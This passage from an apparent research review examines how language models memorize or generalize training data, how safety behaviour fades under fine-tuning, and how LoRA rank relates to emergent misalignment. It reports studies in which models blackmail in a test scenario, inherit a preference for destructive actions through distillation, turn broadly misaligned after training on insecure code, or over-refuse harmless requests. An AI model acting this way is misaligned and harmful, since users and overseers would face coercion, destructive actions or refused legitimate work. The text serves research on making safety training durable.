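More thorough memorization led to better generalization. For facts about authors, a model trained for only three passes in the first phase recalled 48% of the facts when given the token, and after the second phase it answered 35% of newly worded questions. With six passes in the first phase, it recalled every fact and later answered 89% of the questions. With ten passes, it answered 98%. A second phase with only one fact, repeated eight times, was enough to reach about 75%.

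The model still needed to have stored each answer. In the second phase, it learned to answer a question about someone's mother with the name after [X]. A value has to guide the model in situations for which it has no stored answer, which is a harder kind of generalization. Even with facts, the models did worse when they had to do more than retrieve a name. On questions that reversed a relation, such as naming the child instead of the mother, accuracy rose from zero to only 26%, although it was 100% when the fact was in the prompt.

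The flexibility can also be harmful. When Wu and colleagues taught a model that 50 of the memorized mothers were abusing their children, it extended the accusation to the other 50 pairs, while still answering the original question correctly. A developer who has trained a model to memorize harmless examples therefore can't assume that later training won't change how the model interprets them.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues found in *Reason to Rote* that memorization can depend on a general method. They trained models on addition and simple relational reasoning with some wrong labels. The models memorized the wrong answers but still computed the intermediate steps of the correct solution while retrieving them. Bayat and colleagues' classifier memorized exceptions instead of learning the core feature, whereas these models learned the general method as well as the exceptions, perhaps because most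 of the labels were correct and no shortcut explained the correct labels.

### Removing the examples that show a trait

If a model learned an unwanted trait from particular training examples, removing them should remove the trait. Google DeepMind researchers had reason to try this with Gemini. The company's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that versions of Gemini trained with only pretraining and SFT behaved much like the released models on safety tests, so changing the SFT data seemed a promising way to change Gemini's behavior.

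Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, from June 2026, explains why removing examples often works less well than expected. It covers three traits: doubting that the year is 2026, blackmailing someone in a contrived test scenario, and expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly says the model is wrong. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses in one version, while another used OLMo's original responses, which came from two other models.

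Date confusion and blackmail appeared with the Gemini responses but not with the OLMo responses to the same prompts. To find the prompts responsible, the researchers picked out 734 where either response mentioned a date, for date confusion, and 540 where either response involved role-play, for blackmail. The table shows the result for each trait.

| Chosen prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
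|---|---|---|
| Gemini responses | OLMo responses | present |
| OLMo responses | Gemini responses | absent |
| removed | Gemini responses | still present |
| removed | OLMo responses | still absent |

The model hasn't memorized the trait from the chosen examples in the counterfactual sense, because the third row shows that it doesn't need them. Changing only their responses can still add or remove the trait, as in the first two rows, which makes it look as if the examples contain it.

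Replacing a response has a larger effect than removing it. If the developer deletes every prompt about dates, nothing in the data shows how to treat a date, and the model follows whatever the other Gemini responses suggest. An OLMo response to the same prompt shows it a different way to behave. The researchers don't know how the other Gemini responses suggest the trait. Those responses may contain mild versions of it that the filter missed, or together they may imply a character who would also doubt the date.

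Blackmail was especially easy to pass on. It increased when the researchers used Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts where one of the models refused, less than 1% of the data. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when they switched from Gemini's own SFT prompts to OLMo's, and changing the model that wrote the responses made little difference. These results are preliminary and don't show that filtering always fails.

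Traits can also survive filters in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a keyword filter removed the obvious cases from the outputs of an agent that preferred destructive actions. A language model then checked 1,200 examples and found only one more to remove. The new model scored 41.8% on the measure of how much of the preference it had picked up with this check and 35.5% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

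*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes earlier work in which a trait still passed from a teacher model to a student trained on its outputs after researchers paraphrased the whole dataset, so the exact wording can't have carried the trait. Adding distinct examples may not help if they all come from the same model. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that using more separately generated, filtered examples can make the teacher's hidden trait easier to recover from the student.

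### Deduplication in safety and preference data

Developers deduplicate and diversify this kind of data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained a family of reward models, removed preference pairs whose conversation and both responses exactly matched another pair's. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used five models to write the safe and unsafe responses in its safety data. But both steps were parts of larger training recipes, so we can't tell from the finished models what either step contributed.

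Removing exact duplicates can leave a shortcut in the training data. *RM-R1* (2025), which describes another reward model, found that in one part of a public preference dataset, every rejected response contained a stray formatting marker and no accepted response did. A reward model could get all those pairs right by looking for the marker. Removing duplicates wouldn't have helped, since the pairs were otherwise different, and *RM-R1* discarded that whole part of the dataset.

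Other experiments come closer to testing the effect on conduct, but each changes something else:

- **Removing bad pairs.** *SAFER* (2025) used a reward model's internal features to find preference pairs that were mislabeled or of low quality. Removing about 4% of the pairs gave the best safety scores, 94.2 for a reward model with 1 billion parameters and 96.5 for one with 3 billion. Removing more did not help further, which the researchers attribute to the loss of rare boundary cases.
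- **Repeating harmless data.** In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), training for three passes instead of one seldom made much difference to how often models complied with harmful requests in English. The repeated examples were ordinary instructions, not safety examples.
- **Adding safety data.** *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding too many safety examples could make a model refuse harmless requests, so which examples a developer adds matters as well as how many.

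Behavior improved most clearly when researchers added the right kind of variety, such as the 248 harmless rewrites that Xue and colleagues matched to their harmful requests. No published experiment appears to separate the effect of deduplicating safety or preference data from the effect of adding variety, and then measure behavior on new cases. Sheikh's three-way comparison could be adapted to do this by using refusals instead of solutions and testing whether the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that contain sensitive words.

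The result would probably depend on which examples have copies. In the earlier dataset of 1,000 requests, 900 fit the keyword rule and 100 are exceptions. If the 900 are copies of only 200 different requests, removing the copies raises the exceptions from 10% of the data to 33%, and the keyword rule becomes a much worse fit. But suppose all 900 are different, and a developer has included each exception nine times to balance them. Automatic deduplication would delete the extra copies, and the keyword rule would again fit 90% of the data.

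## What is forgotten first, and whether trained behaviour lasts

Deduplication reduces how often a model trains on an example. Later training on other data can weaken what the model learned from that example. The evidence only partly supports the idea that this forgetting removes memorized details and leaves general rules intact, which would let developers reduce memorization just by training for longer. Safety behavior can fade too.

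### Forgetting events

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, defined forgetting for a single training example. Let acc(*i*, *t*) be 1 if the network classifies example *i* correctly after *t* training steps, and 0 if it doesn't. A forgetting event occurs when

$$\text{acc}(i,t)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{acc}(i,t+1)=0$$

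Checking every example after every step would take too much computing power, so the researchers checked each one only when it came up again in training.

In one study, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, never forgot 31.3% of its examples once it had learned them. These tended to be typical images, such as a plane against a clear sky. The network forgot unusual images more often. When the researchers gave 20% of the images random labels, those images were among the most forgotten, and the network retained none of them throughout training.

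But the often-forgotten images were generally the most useful. The researchers could remove the 30% of images that the network forgot least without reducing its accuracy on new ones, whereas removing random images quickly reduced it. Removing often-forgotten images generally did more harm, although a few of the most forgotten ones, perhaps mislabeled, seemed to make the network worse. Forgetting can therefore remove exceptions that a model needs as well as errors that harm it.

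### How memorized examples fade

A network may misclassify an example and still contain traces of it. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, looked for such traces by testing whether an attacker could tell that a model had trained on an example. In one experiment, they added made-up phrases to the training data of a speech recognition model and later removed them. They measured memorization by exposure:

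$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of possible phrases}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the true phrase})$$

If there were 1,024 possible phrases, exposure would be 10 if the model ranked the true phrase as the most likely and 1 if it ranked it 512th. For phrases repeated 20 times, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the first 10,000 steps after their removal, which made them about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, it was about 2, slightly above the level for phrases the model had never seen.

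Jagielski and colleagues also found that image classifiers forgot difficult examples more slowly than easy ones. This seems to contradict Toneva and colleagues, but the two studies define forgetting differently. Suppose a network gives a mislabeled photograph's label a probability of 1% if it has never seen the photograph, 90% just after training on it and 30% some time later. The network has forgotten the photograph by Toneva and colleagues' definition, because it no longer predicts the label, but not by Jagielski and colleagues', because 30% is still far above 1%. A typical photograph's label might get 98% if the network has never seen the photograph and 99% if it has, so the network classifies it correctly either way and has hardly any specific memory of it to lose.

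Later studies found that language models forget much of what they memorize, though often not all of it. In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), a 2.7-billion-parameter model memorized part of a special batch of text. After the batch was removed from the training data, the share the model remembered fell, then levelled off. *Hubble* (2025) reports that models began to forget even passages inserted 256 times once the insertions stopped. Apparent forgetting can also reverse. According to *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), models that had stopped reproducing some email addresses began reproducing them again when later training text overlapped with the addresses.

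Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran the most carefully controlled of these experiments. They repeated the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B with new documents inserted, choosing one from each of 7,814 matched pairs by coin flip. They then measured how much more likely each inserted document had become than its partner, using the official model as a baseline. Documents seen once in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of mid-training. SFT, DPO and RL left 89% of the remaining average effect intact, perhaps because these stages are much shorter, but they changed which documents left the clearest traces.

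Rare examples don't always fade first, either. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied sequences that the Pythia models could recite after training. For sequences that appeared more than five times in the data, updates from other text tended to undo the memory, so it lasted only because the sequence was repeated. For rarer sequences, those updates had almost no effect on average. Because the study included only sequences that the models could still recite, it shows that some rare sequences last without any repetition, but not that most do.

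### Why later training might filter out memorization

Suppose a base model refuses 30% of harmful requests. After safety training, it refuses 99% of the requests it trained on and 90% of similar new ones. Of the 69-point improvement on the training requests, 9 points are specific to those requests and 60 are general. We can't infer from this split alone that further training will remove the 9 points first and leave most of the 60.

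This is plausible while the model continues to train on similar data. Every photograph of a plane helps a network recognize other planes, but only the mislabeled photograph itself reinforces its wrong label. But if the model then trains only on arithmetic, nothing in the new data reinforces its refusals, whether they depend on a rule or on stored examples.

A shortcut, like a rule, can be reinforced by many examples. In the earlier dataset of 1,000 requests, 900 reinforce the keyword rule, while a memorized exception may have only its own example to reinforce it. If the model forgets the exceptions, it could go back to refusing to help with Python processes. If the exceptions are still in the training data, the model may memorize them again.

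### Safety behavior fades on harmless data

Many experiments show that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3 8B on mathematics problems and tested it on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that includes attempts to get around refusals. The share of unsafe responses rose from 10.50% before fine-tuning to 21.48% after 3,000 steps and 22.88% after 7,000.

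Fine-tuning on very little data can be enough to weaken safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers fine-tuned all of a model's parameters on 100 harmless examples. Even when they chose examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety training, the models complied with more than 52% of harmful test requests.

Safety training usually includes many similar refusals, so much of what a model learns from it should be general. This general learning can still fade quickly, while faint traces of single documents survive all of post-training. The studies used different models and measures, so we can't compare their rates of fading, but a behavior clearly doesn't last just because it is general.

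A model that stops refusing may still be able to recognize harm. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial language in which each symbol could expand in six ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three. The models soon stopped producing the other three expansions, but they continued to interpret them correctly in the input for far longer.

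The learning rate affected these two kinds of forgetting differently. After *t* steps with learning rate *η*, a consistent push moves the weights a distance proportional to *ηt*, but random pushes partly cancel, so the distance grows only as *η*√*t*. The number of steps needed was therefore proportional to 1/*η* for suppressing a behavior and 1/*η*² for losing the underlying representation. With a tenth of the learning rate, suppression would take 10 times as many steps and losing the representation would take 100 times as many. Weight decay could speed up the loss of the representation, while a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights could delay or prevent it.

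The researchers saw a similar pattern in a model trained on English and French. When fine-tuned on English alone, it stopped writing French in well under 100 steps, but the ability returned immediately if they reintroduced French text before about step 100. They didn't test refusals. If refusals behave the same way, a short fine-tuning run on harmless data may suppress them without removing the model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

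### The elasticity account

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are elastic, meaning that they tend to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining. Their argument starts from data compression. A token to which a model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to encode, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text is therefore equivalent to training it to compress text. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most bits by fitting the largest dataset well.

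Let *D*₁ be the pretraining data, *D*₂ the much smaller alignment data and *D*₃ a still smaller dataset used for further fine-tuning. If *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ measure how poorly the model compresses the first two, the main theorem is

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|},\quad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, further fine-tuning worsens the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast.

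However, the theorem assumes the model trains on all three datasets together. Developers train on them in sequence, so the most recent data may have far more influence than its size alone would give it. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution of responses, and Ji and colleagues identify this assumption as the proof's main limitation.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on a smaller number of negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews wrote more positive text at first, but they turned negative faster in the second stage and ended up more negative. The drop in positivity slowed over time, which the researchers interpret as the model nearing its pretrained behavior. They found the same pattern when they trained models on safe conversations and then on unsafe ones. The initial drop was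 faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

These results don't show that the models were returning to their pretrained behavior. The second stage directly taught the opposite of the first, so a model that simply learned the new data well would also change quickly. The results also don't fit well with the theorem, which implies that a larger alignment dataset should make the trained behavior harder to disturb. The experiment didn't test harmless data, where the loss of safety is most surprising.

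*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists elasticity as one of several explanations for that loss. Other explanations are that refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens, that safety depends on a small part of the network, and that the loss depends on how similar the new data is to the safety data. More than one could be true.

### Rehearsing selected safety examples

The most direct remedy is to keep some safety examples in the later training data. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* tested which examples work best. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 50 and 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483. Their behavior-aware sampling method selected only refusals of harmful requests, drawn evenly from different categories of harm. They then scored the models' responses to 700 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 (harmless)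 to 4 (severely harmful).

| Safety examples added | Harm score, random choice | Harm score, behavior-aware choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

With 150 examples, behavior-aware sampling halved the harm score and lowered the attack success rate on a second benchmark to 20%, compared with 27% for random examples. As the number of examples grew, the advantage over random choice mostly disappeared and refusals of harmless requests increased.

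It is unclear how much safety the main experiment preserved. The paper doesn't say that its Llama 2 model was the chat version. If it was a base model, it had no refusal training to forget, and the examples taught it to refuse for the first time. The method also worked on chat models, but its advantage was smaller. With 100 examples, the chat version of Llama 3 scored 0.70 using the method and 0.83 when the examples were chosen at random.

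### Replaying examples that the model writes itself

Companies rarely publish their safety data, so developers who adapt a released model often have no safety examples to replay during training. With generative replay, they use examples the model generates instead. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and Qiu, 2026) found that replaying a model's own samples nearly eliminated forgetting, except when the model had little spare capacity and had to overwrite old knowledge to learn anything new.

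Fang and colleagues adapt this idea to safety in four steps:

1. Prompt the chat model to write requests on safety topics, then have it answer them.
2. Remove near copies, irrelevant requests and text that the model finds unusually easy or hard to predict.
3. Use a safety classifier to find unsafe answers and replace them with safe ones.
4. Mix the examples into the new training data, where they make up 10% of the total. Up to half of them are the corrected examples.

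The researchers tested this on four models and five harmless tasks, including mathematics and medical questions. The table shows the average share of unsafe responses across four safety test sets.

| Safety data added | OLMo 2, unsafe (%) | Llama 3, unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 |
| OLMo 2's original safety data | 0.60 | not available |
| Model's own examples, unprocessed | 0.55 | 5.91 |
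| Filtered, unsafe answers removed | 0.55 | 4.99 |
| Filtered, unsafe answers corrected | 0.50 | 0.58 |

For OLMo 2, the model's own examples worked about as well as the original data, even without correction. Replay alone did little for Llama 3, and almost all the improvement came from correcting the unsafe answers. With the corrected examples, Llama 3's unsafe response rate on WildJailbreak fell below 1%, compared with 10.50% before any fine-tuning. Replaying existing behavior can't explain why the model became safer than it was originally.

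More replay wasn't always better. When Llama 3 trained on mathematics, raising the share of safety examples from 10% to 30% increased the rate of unsafe responses on WildJailbreak from 0.86% to 8.07%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra examples add noise. They didn't measure refusals of harmless requests.

### A preserved value or a refreshed memory

Both remedies rehearse examples, but the model's memory of those particular requests can't fully explain why they work, because the tests used different ones. The rehearsed examples did cover many of the same kinds of harm as the tests, so a model could pass by learning to refuse familiar kinds of request, or by relying on sensitive words, which would also fit the increase in overrefusal.

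A better test would leave some kinds of harm out of the rehearsal. A developer could rehearse refusals about fraud and weapons, for example, but not about stalking, and then fine-tune the model on harmless data. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Request after fine-tuning | Refreshed memory | Refreshed keyword rule | Preserved value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsed request about fraud | refuses | refuses | refuses |
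| New request about fraud, same sensitive words | answers | refuses | refuses |
| Request about stalking, no sensitive words | answers | answers | refuses |
| Harmless request with sensitive words | answers | refuses | answers |

For each kind of harmful request, the developer could calculate how much of the original improvement remains:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

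Here *s* is the refusal rate, measured on the base model, on the safety-trained model before the harmless fine-tuning, and on the same model afterward. Suppose the rates for requests about stalking are 30%, 90% and 45%. Retention is then 25%, even if the model still refuses every rehearsed request. Comparing it with a second model, fine-tuned without rehearsal, would show whether rehearsal affected refusals of requests about stalking.

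The same measurements could test whether a model forgets memorized examples first. In the earlier example, the safety-trained model refused 99% of its training requests and 90% of similar new ones. If both rates fell to 50% after harmless fine-tuning, the model would have lost all 9 points of example-specific memory and 40 of the 60 points of general improvement. The developer could then retrain it on a few refusals about fraud. If refusals about stalking also returned, the model had probably kept some general ability to recognize harm and only stopped acting on it.

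## Model size and low-rank fine-tuning

Later training weakens some memorized examples and leaves traces of others, so a developer can't count on it to remove them. A developer can instead give the model too little room to store them, by using a smaller model or by letting fine-tuning change only a small part of a large one. Whether this works depends on how much example-specific information the model can store (its capacity) and how much the training data contain.

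### How many bits a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training language models on random text. They drew each of 64 tokens at random from 2,048 possibilities, so every sequence contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits of information. No rule can predict such a sequence. A model that hasn't seen it therefore needs at least 704 bits, on average, to encode it, and a model that has memorized part of it needs fewer:

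$$\text{mem}(x) = 704 - \big(-\log_2 p(x)\big)$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability the trained model gives to sequence *x*. If that probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, encoding the sequence with the model takes 100 bits, and the model has memorized the other 604.

Morris and colleagues trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of these sequences. The total memorized bits rose with dataset size and then levelled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained with 16-bit numbers averaged 3.51 and models trained with 32-bit numbers averaged 3.83, so doubling the precision added only 9%. But the figure depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for transformers that had to memorize random labels.

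Morris and colleagues then used real web text, where a model can lower its loss by memorizing passages or by learning patterns they share. Larger models memorized more, and a model of a given size memorized less of each passage as the dataset grew. Predictions of new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. One theory they offer is that a model that can't store passages separately has to share information between them, which leads it to generalize.

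This supports the idea that limited capacity can push a language model from memorizing toward generalizing. But a shortcut also captures information shared across examples, so limited capacity could favor shortcuts too. In the earlier dataset of 1,000 requests, a model with little capacity could save much of it by learning one keyword that predicts 900 of the responses instead of memorizing them individually.

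### What a low-rank adapter can store

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights. For a weight matrix *W* with *d*_out rows and *d*_in columns, it trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and adds their product:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d_{\text{out}}\times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times d_{\text{in}}}$$

Here *r* is the rank and *α* is a fixed scale. The two matrices have *r*(*d*_in + *d*_out) parameters in total, and all such pairs in a model make up an adapter. With rank 1, *B* is a single column and *A* is a single row, so the adapter can respond to only one pattern in the input to each adapted weight matrix, by adding one pattern to the output.

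A rank-1 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 parameters, compared with about 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Adapting one such matrix in each of 32 layers takes 262,144 parameters, which could store roughly 940,000 bits at 3.6 bits per parameter.

The training data might contain 1,000 refusals of 300 tokens each. If the model can already predict most of the wording, so that each token carries 1 bit of new information, memorizing all the refusals takes 300,000 bits. That is less than a third of the adapter's estimated capacity.

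The estimate applies only roughly to low-rank fine-tuning, because Morris and colleagues trained whole models from scratch. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied the same test to adapters on frozen models and mostly found lower figures. Adapters placed on a model's MLP layers, which process each token position separately, stored much more than adapters placed on its attention layers, which move information between positions.

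| Source of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity of the example adapter (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole models | 3.6 | 940,000 |
| Rank-1 adapter on all linear layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 524,000 |
| Rank-3 adapter on the attention layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.53 | 139,000 |

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix usually belongs to an attention layer, so the lowest estimate, 0.53 bits per parameter, may be the most relevant. It would leave room for fewer than half of the refusals. But this estimate could be too low, because attention adapters on a much smaller model stored 2.03 bits per parameter, and the result on Qwen2.5-0.5B was sensitive to the learning rate.

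Developers also often adapt several matrices in each layer. Tan and colleagues count about 40 million parameters in a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. A rank-1 version would have about 2.5 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store 5 million bits, about 17 times the amount needed to store the refusals, so a low rank does not necessarily prevent memorization.

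Memorizing exceptions can take far less room than memorizing whole responses. A model with a keyword rule only has to record which 100 of the 1,000 requests break the rule. In principle, this takes

$$\log_2\binom{1000}{100} \approx 464 \text{ bits}$$

A real model would need more, because it has to recognize those requests from their text. Still, the lowest estimate in the table is about 300 times this amount, so an adapter too small to reproduce its refusals word for word could easily have room to store the keyword rule and the exceptions.

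### How much capacity fine-tuning uses

A model's capacity limits how much it can memorize, but it may memorize far less than that limit. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions, once with SFT and once with the RL algorithm GRPO. Both methods raised accuracy on new additions from 77% to about 94% or slightly more. They then compared how many bits each adapter saved in encoding its training answers and similar new answers, using adapters trained on other additions to correct for differences in difficulty. The SFT adapter had stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples, and the RL adapter about 57. At 2 bits per parameter, each could have held about 4.4 million bits.

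The rules of addition already predict the answers, so storing the answers separately would hardly have lowered the loss. In a second task, Tan and colleagues added questions about random codes that nothing else in the training data could predict. SFT stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes. RL stored none of it, because the model almost never guessed a code correctly and so almost never earned a reward. Even for codes that appeared 64 times in the training set, at most 10 of the model's 1,536 attempts were right.

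To a model with a keyword rule, an exception is like one of these codes, because the rule doesn't predict the response. SFT can make the model store the exception even in a small adapter. RL probably can't unless the model already gives the right response some of the time. Using RL instead of SFT may therefore limit memorization of surprising responses more than using a low rank does. But if the model never gives the right response, it can't learn the value behind that response from the reward either.

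### Safety training with rank-1 adapters

Low rank can have benefits that don't depend on memorization. Developers often add safety training after training a model to reason, and this tends to make its reasoning worse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether LoRA avoids this. They fine-tuned three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals, once updating every parameter and once training only rank-1 adapters on the MLP layers.

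Full fine-tuning and LoRA made the model about equally safe. Full fine-tuning reduced scores in mathematics, science and coding, while LoRA kept them close to the original model's. Among the ranks tested on the 14-billion-parameter model, rank 1 gave the best balance between safety and competition mathematics, and close to the best between safety and graduate-level science.

Their explanation is that refusing takes a simple change to the model, and full fine-tuning makes many unnecessary changes besides. They prove a version of this for a linear model. If the new task needs rank *r*_new and the adapter has a higher rank *r*, the loss on the original task is at most about

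$$C\cdot\frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{original}}}$$

Here *C* is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, and *d*_original measures how many directions in the weights the original ability is spread over. Suppose refusing needs rank 1 and the developer uses rank 4. The bound is then 3% of *C* if reasoning is spread over 100 directions, and 60% if it is spread over five. With full fine-tuning, the loss on the original task is at least *C*. The proof assumes that the two tasks use separate directions, which may not hold for refusals and reasoning.

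The theory predicts that LoRA will help less when the original ability is simpler. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found this with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which LoRA couldn't make safe while still following instructions well. But that model was also much smaller than the others and hadn't been through reasoning training, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the result.

These results don't show that training at rank 1 gave the models a more robust value. LoRA preserved reasoning better than full fine-tuning did, but scored only about the same on safety. The safety tests used standard sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT (310 requests) and BeaverTails (14 categories of harm). Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't test prompts designed to defeat refusals or measure overrefusal. The reasoning scores rule out a model that refuses everything, but a model that refuses whenever it sees a sensitive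 word could still do well on both the safety and reasoning tests. Llama Guard 3 judged the responses, and Feng and colleagues found that refusal language can hide harmful content from it and other classifiers.

### Small adapters can spread misbehavior

If a small adapter has no room for a complicated solution, it may make a simple change with broad effects, which can be harmful. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. Both a single rank-1 adapter and rank-32 adapters throughout the model produced emergent misalignment.

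They then trained the misaligned models on good financial advice. About 40 examples seemed to realign a model and protect it against further training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. So the protection may have depended on answer length, a surface cue that even the rank-1 adapter could use.

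Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, give the clearest evidence that low-rank fine-tuning can make misalignment broader. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of different ranks, then measured how often the resulting models gave misaligned answers to general questions and how often they wrote insecure code.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers (%) | Insecure code (%) |
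|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 5.4 |

Full fine-tuning of the instruction-tuned model produced misaligned answers only 0.34% of the time. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter amplifies a malicious persona the model already represents, which helps it write insecure code, because the adapter is too small to learn a solution specific to that task. They think a larger adapter can learn the narrow skill without the persona. They found that low-rank training moved the model's internal activations toward the direction associated with this persona, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it.

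Limited capacity made the model generalize malice more broadly here, as the hypothesis about memorization would suggest. A small adapter trained on good conduct might amplify a benevolent persona in the same way. It could also amplify an existing tendency to refuse anything that sounds dangerous, if refusing fits the examples well enough.

Rank had different effects in other experiments. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on a coding version of Qwen2.5-32B, three times each. Misalignment peaked at around rank 50 and was less common at lower and higher ranks. Cundy argues that the smallest adapters learn too little for the persona to appear. But only around 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions.

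Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found the opposite of Drake and Eberstadt's pattern. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, average misalignment rose from 7% at rank 4 to 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128. They ran each combination of model, dataset and rank only once, but the increase from rank 4 to rank 16 appeared in all four models.

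The training data may explain part of the disagreement. Nghiem and colleagues included bad medical advice, which is openly harmful, as well as insecure code. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers were misaligned, so extra capacity didn't keep the misbehavior narrow. With openly harmful examples, a larger adapter may learn the bad conduct more thoroughly. A developer therefore can't choose a rank that is safe for every dataset.

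### Do larger models generalize values better?

A larger model can memorize more, but it may also have learned to recognize harm more reliably during pretraining. These effects work against each other, and the evidence is mixed.

In the Redwood Research experiments, harmfulness became a stronger feature in a model with 27 billion parameters than in one with 1.7 billion, which suggests that larger models more readily learn a rule based on harm. Similarly, in 16 of Feng and colleagues' 18 comparisons between safety classifiers from the same family, refusal language misled the smaller classifier more often.

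However, model size made little difference in the Deep Value Benchmark, and the widest networks did worst on the exceptions among Sagawa and colleagues' image classifiers.

Emergent misalignment doesn't follow a simple trend with model size either. When Drake and Eberstadt trained on insecure code, the peak at low rank appeared only in the 32-billion-parameter model. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank. But after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the smallest and largest versions gave misaligned answers at similar rates, about 24% and 22%.

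In the earlier example, weight decay favored the keyword rule, with a penalty of 150 units, over the harm rule, with a penalty of 500. A larger model could still learn the harm rule. Suppose it already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and connecting that distinction to refusing adds a penalty of only 60 units. Weight decay would then favor the harm rule, even if the model has plenty of room to memorize the exceptions.

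Researchers could test this by fine-tuning models of several sizes from one family, using adapters with the same number of trainable parameters. The models would then have roughly equal capacity to memorize new examples, but the larger ones would still have learned more in pretraining. If the larger models did better on requests where no sensitive word reveals the harm, such as the one about the neighbour's brakes, their advantage would probably come from what they had already learned about harm.

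## Changing what is taught: reasons, principles and varied situations

A smaller adapter or a stronger penalty limits how much a model can learn from its training examples, but the examples still teach the same thing. Developers can also change what they teach by explaining the reasons for good conduct or showing it in more varied situations. In several 2026 experiments, researchers kept the examples the same and changed only the documents or rewards that went with them. The models generalized differently, which memorization of the examples can't easily explain.

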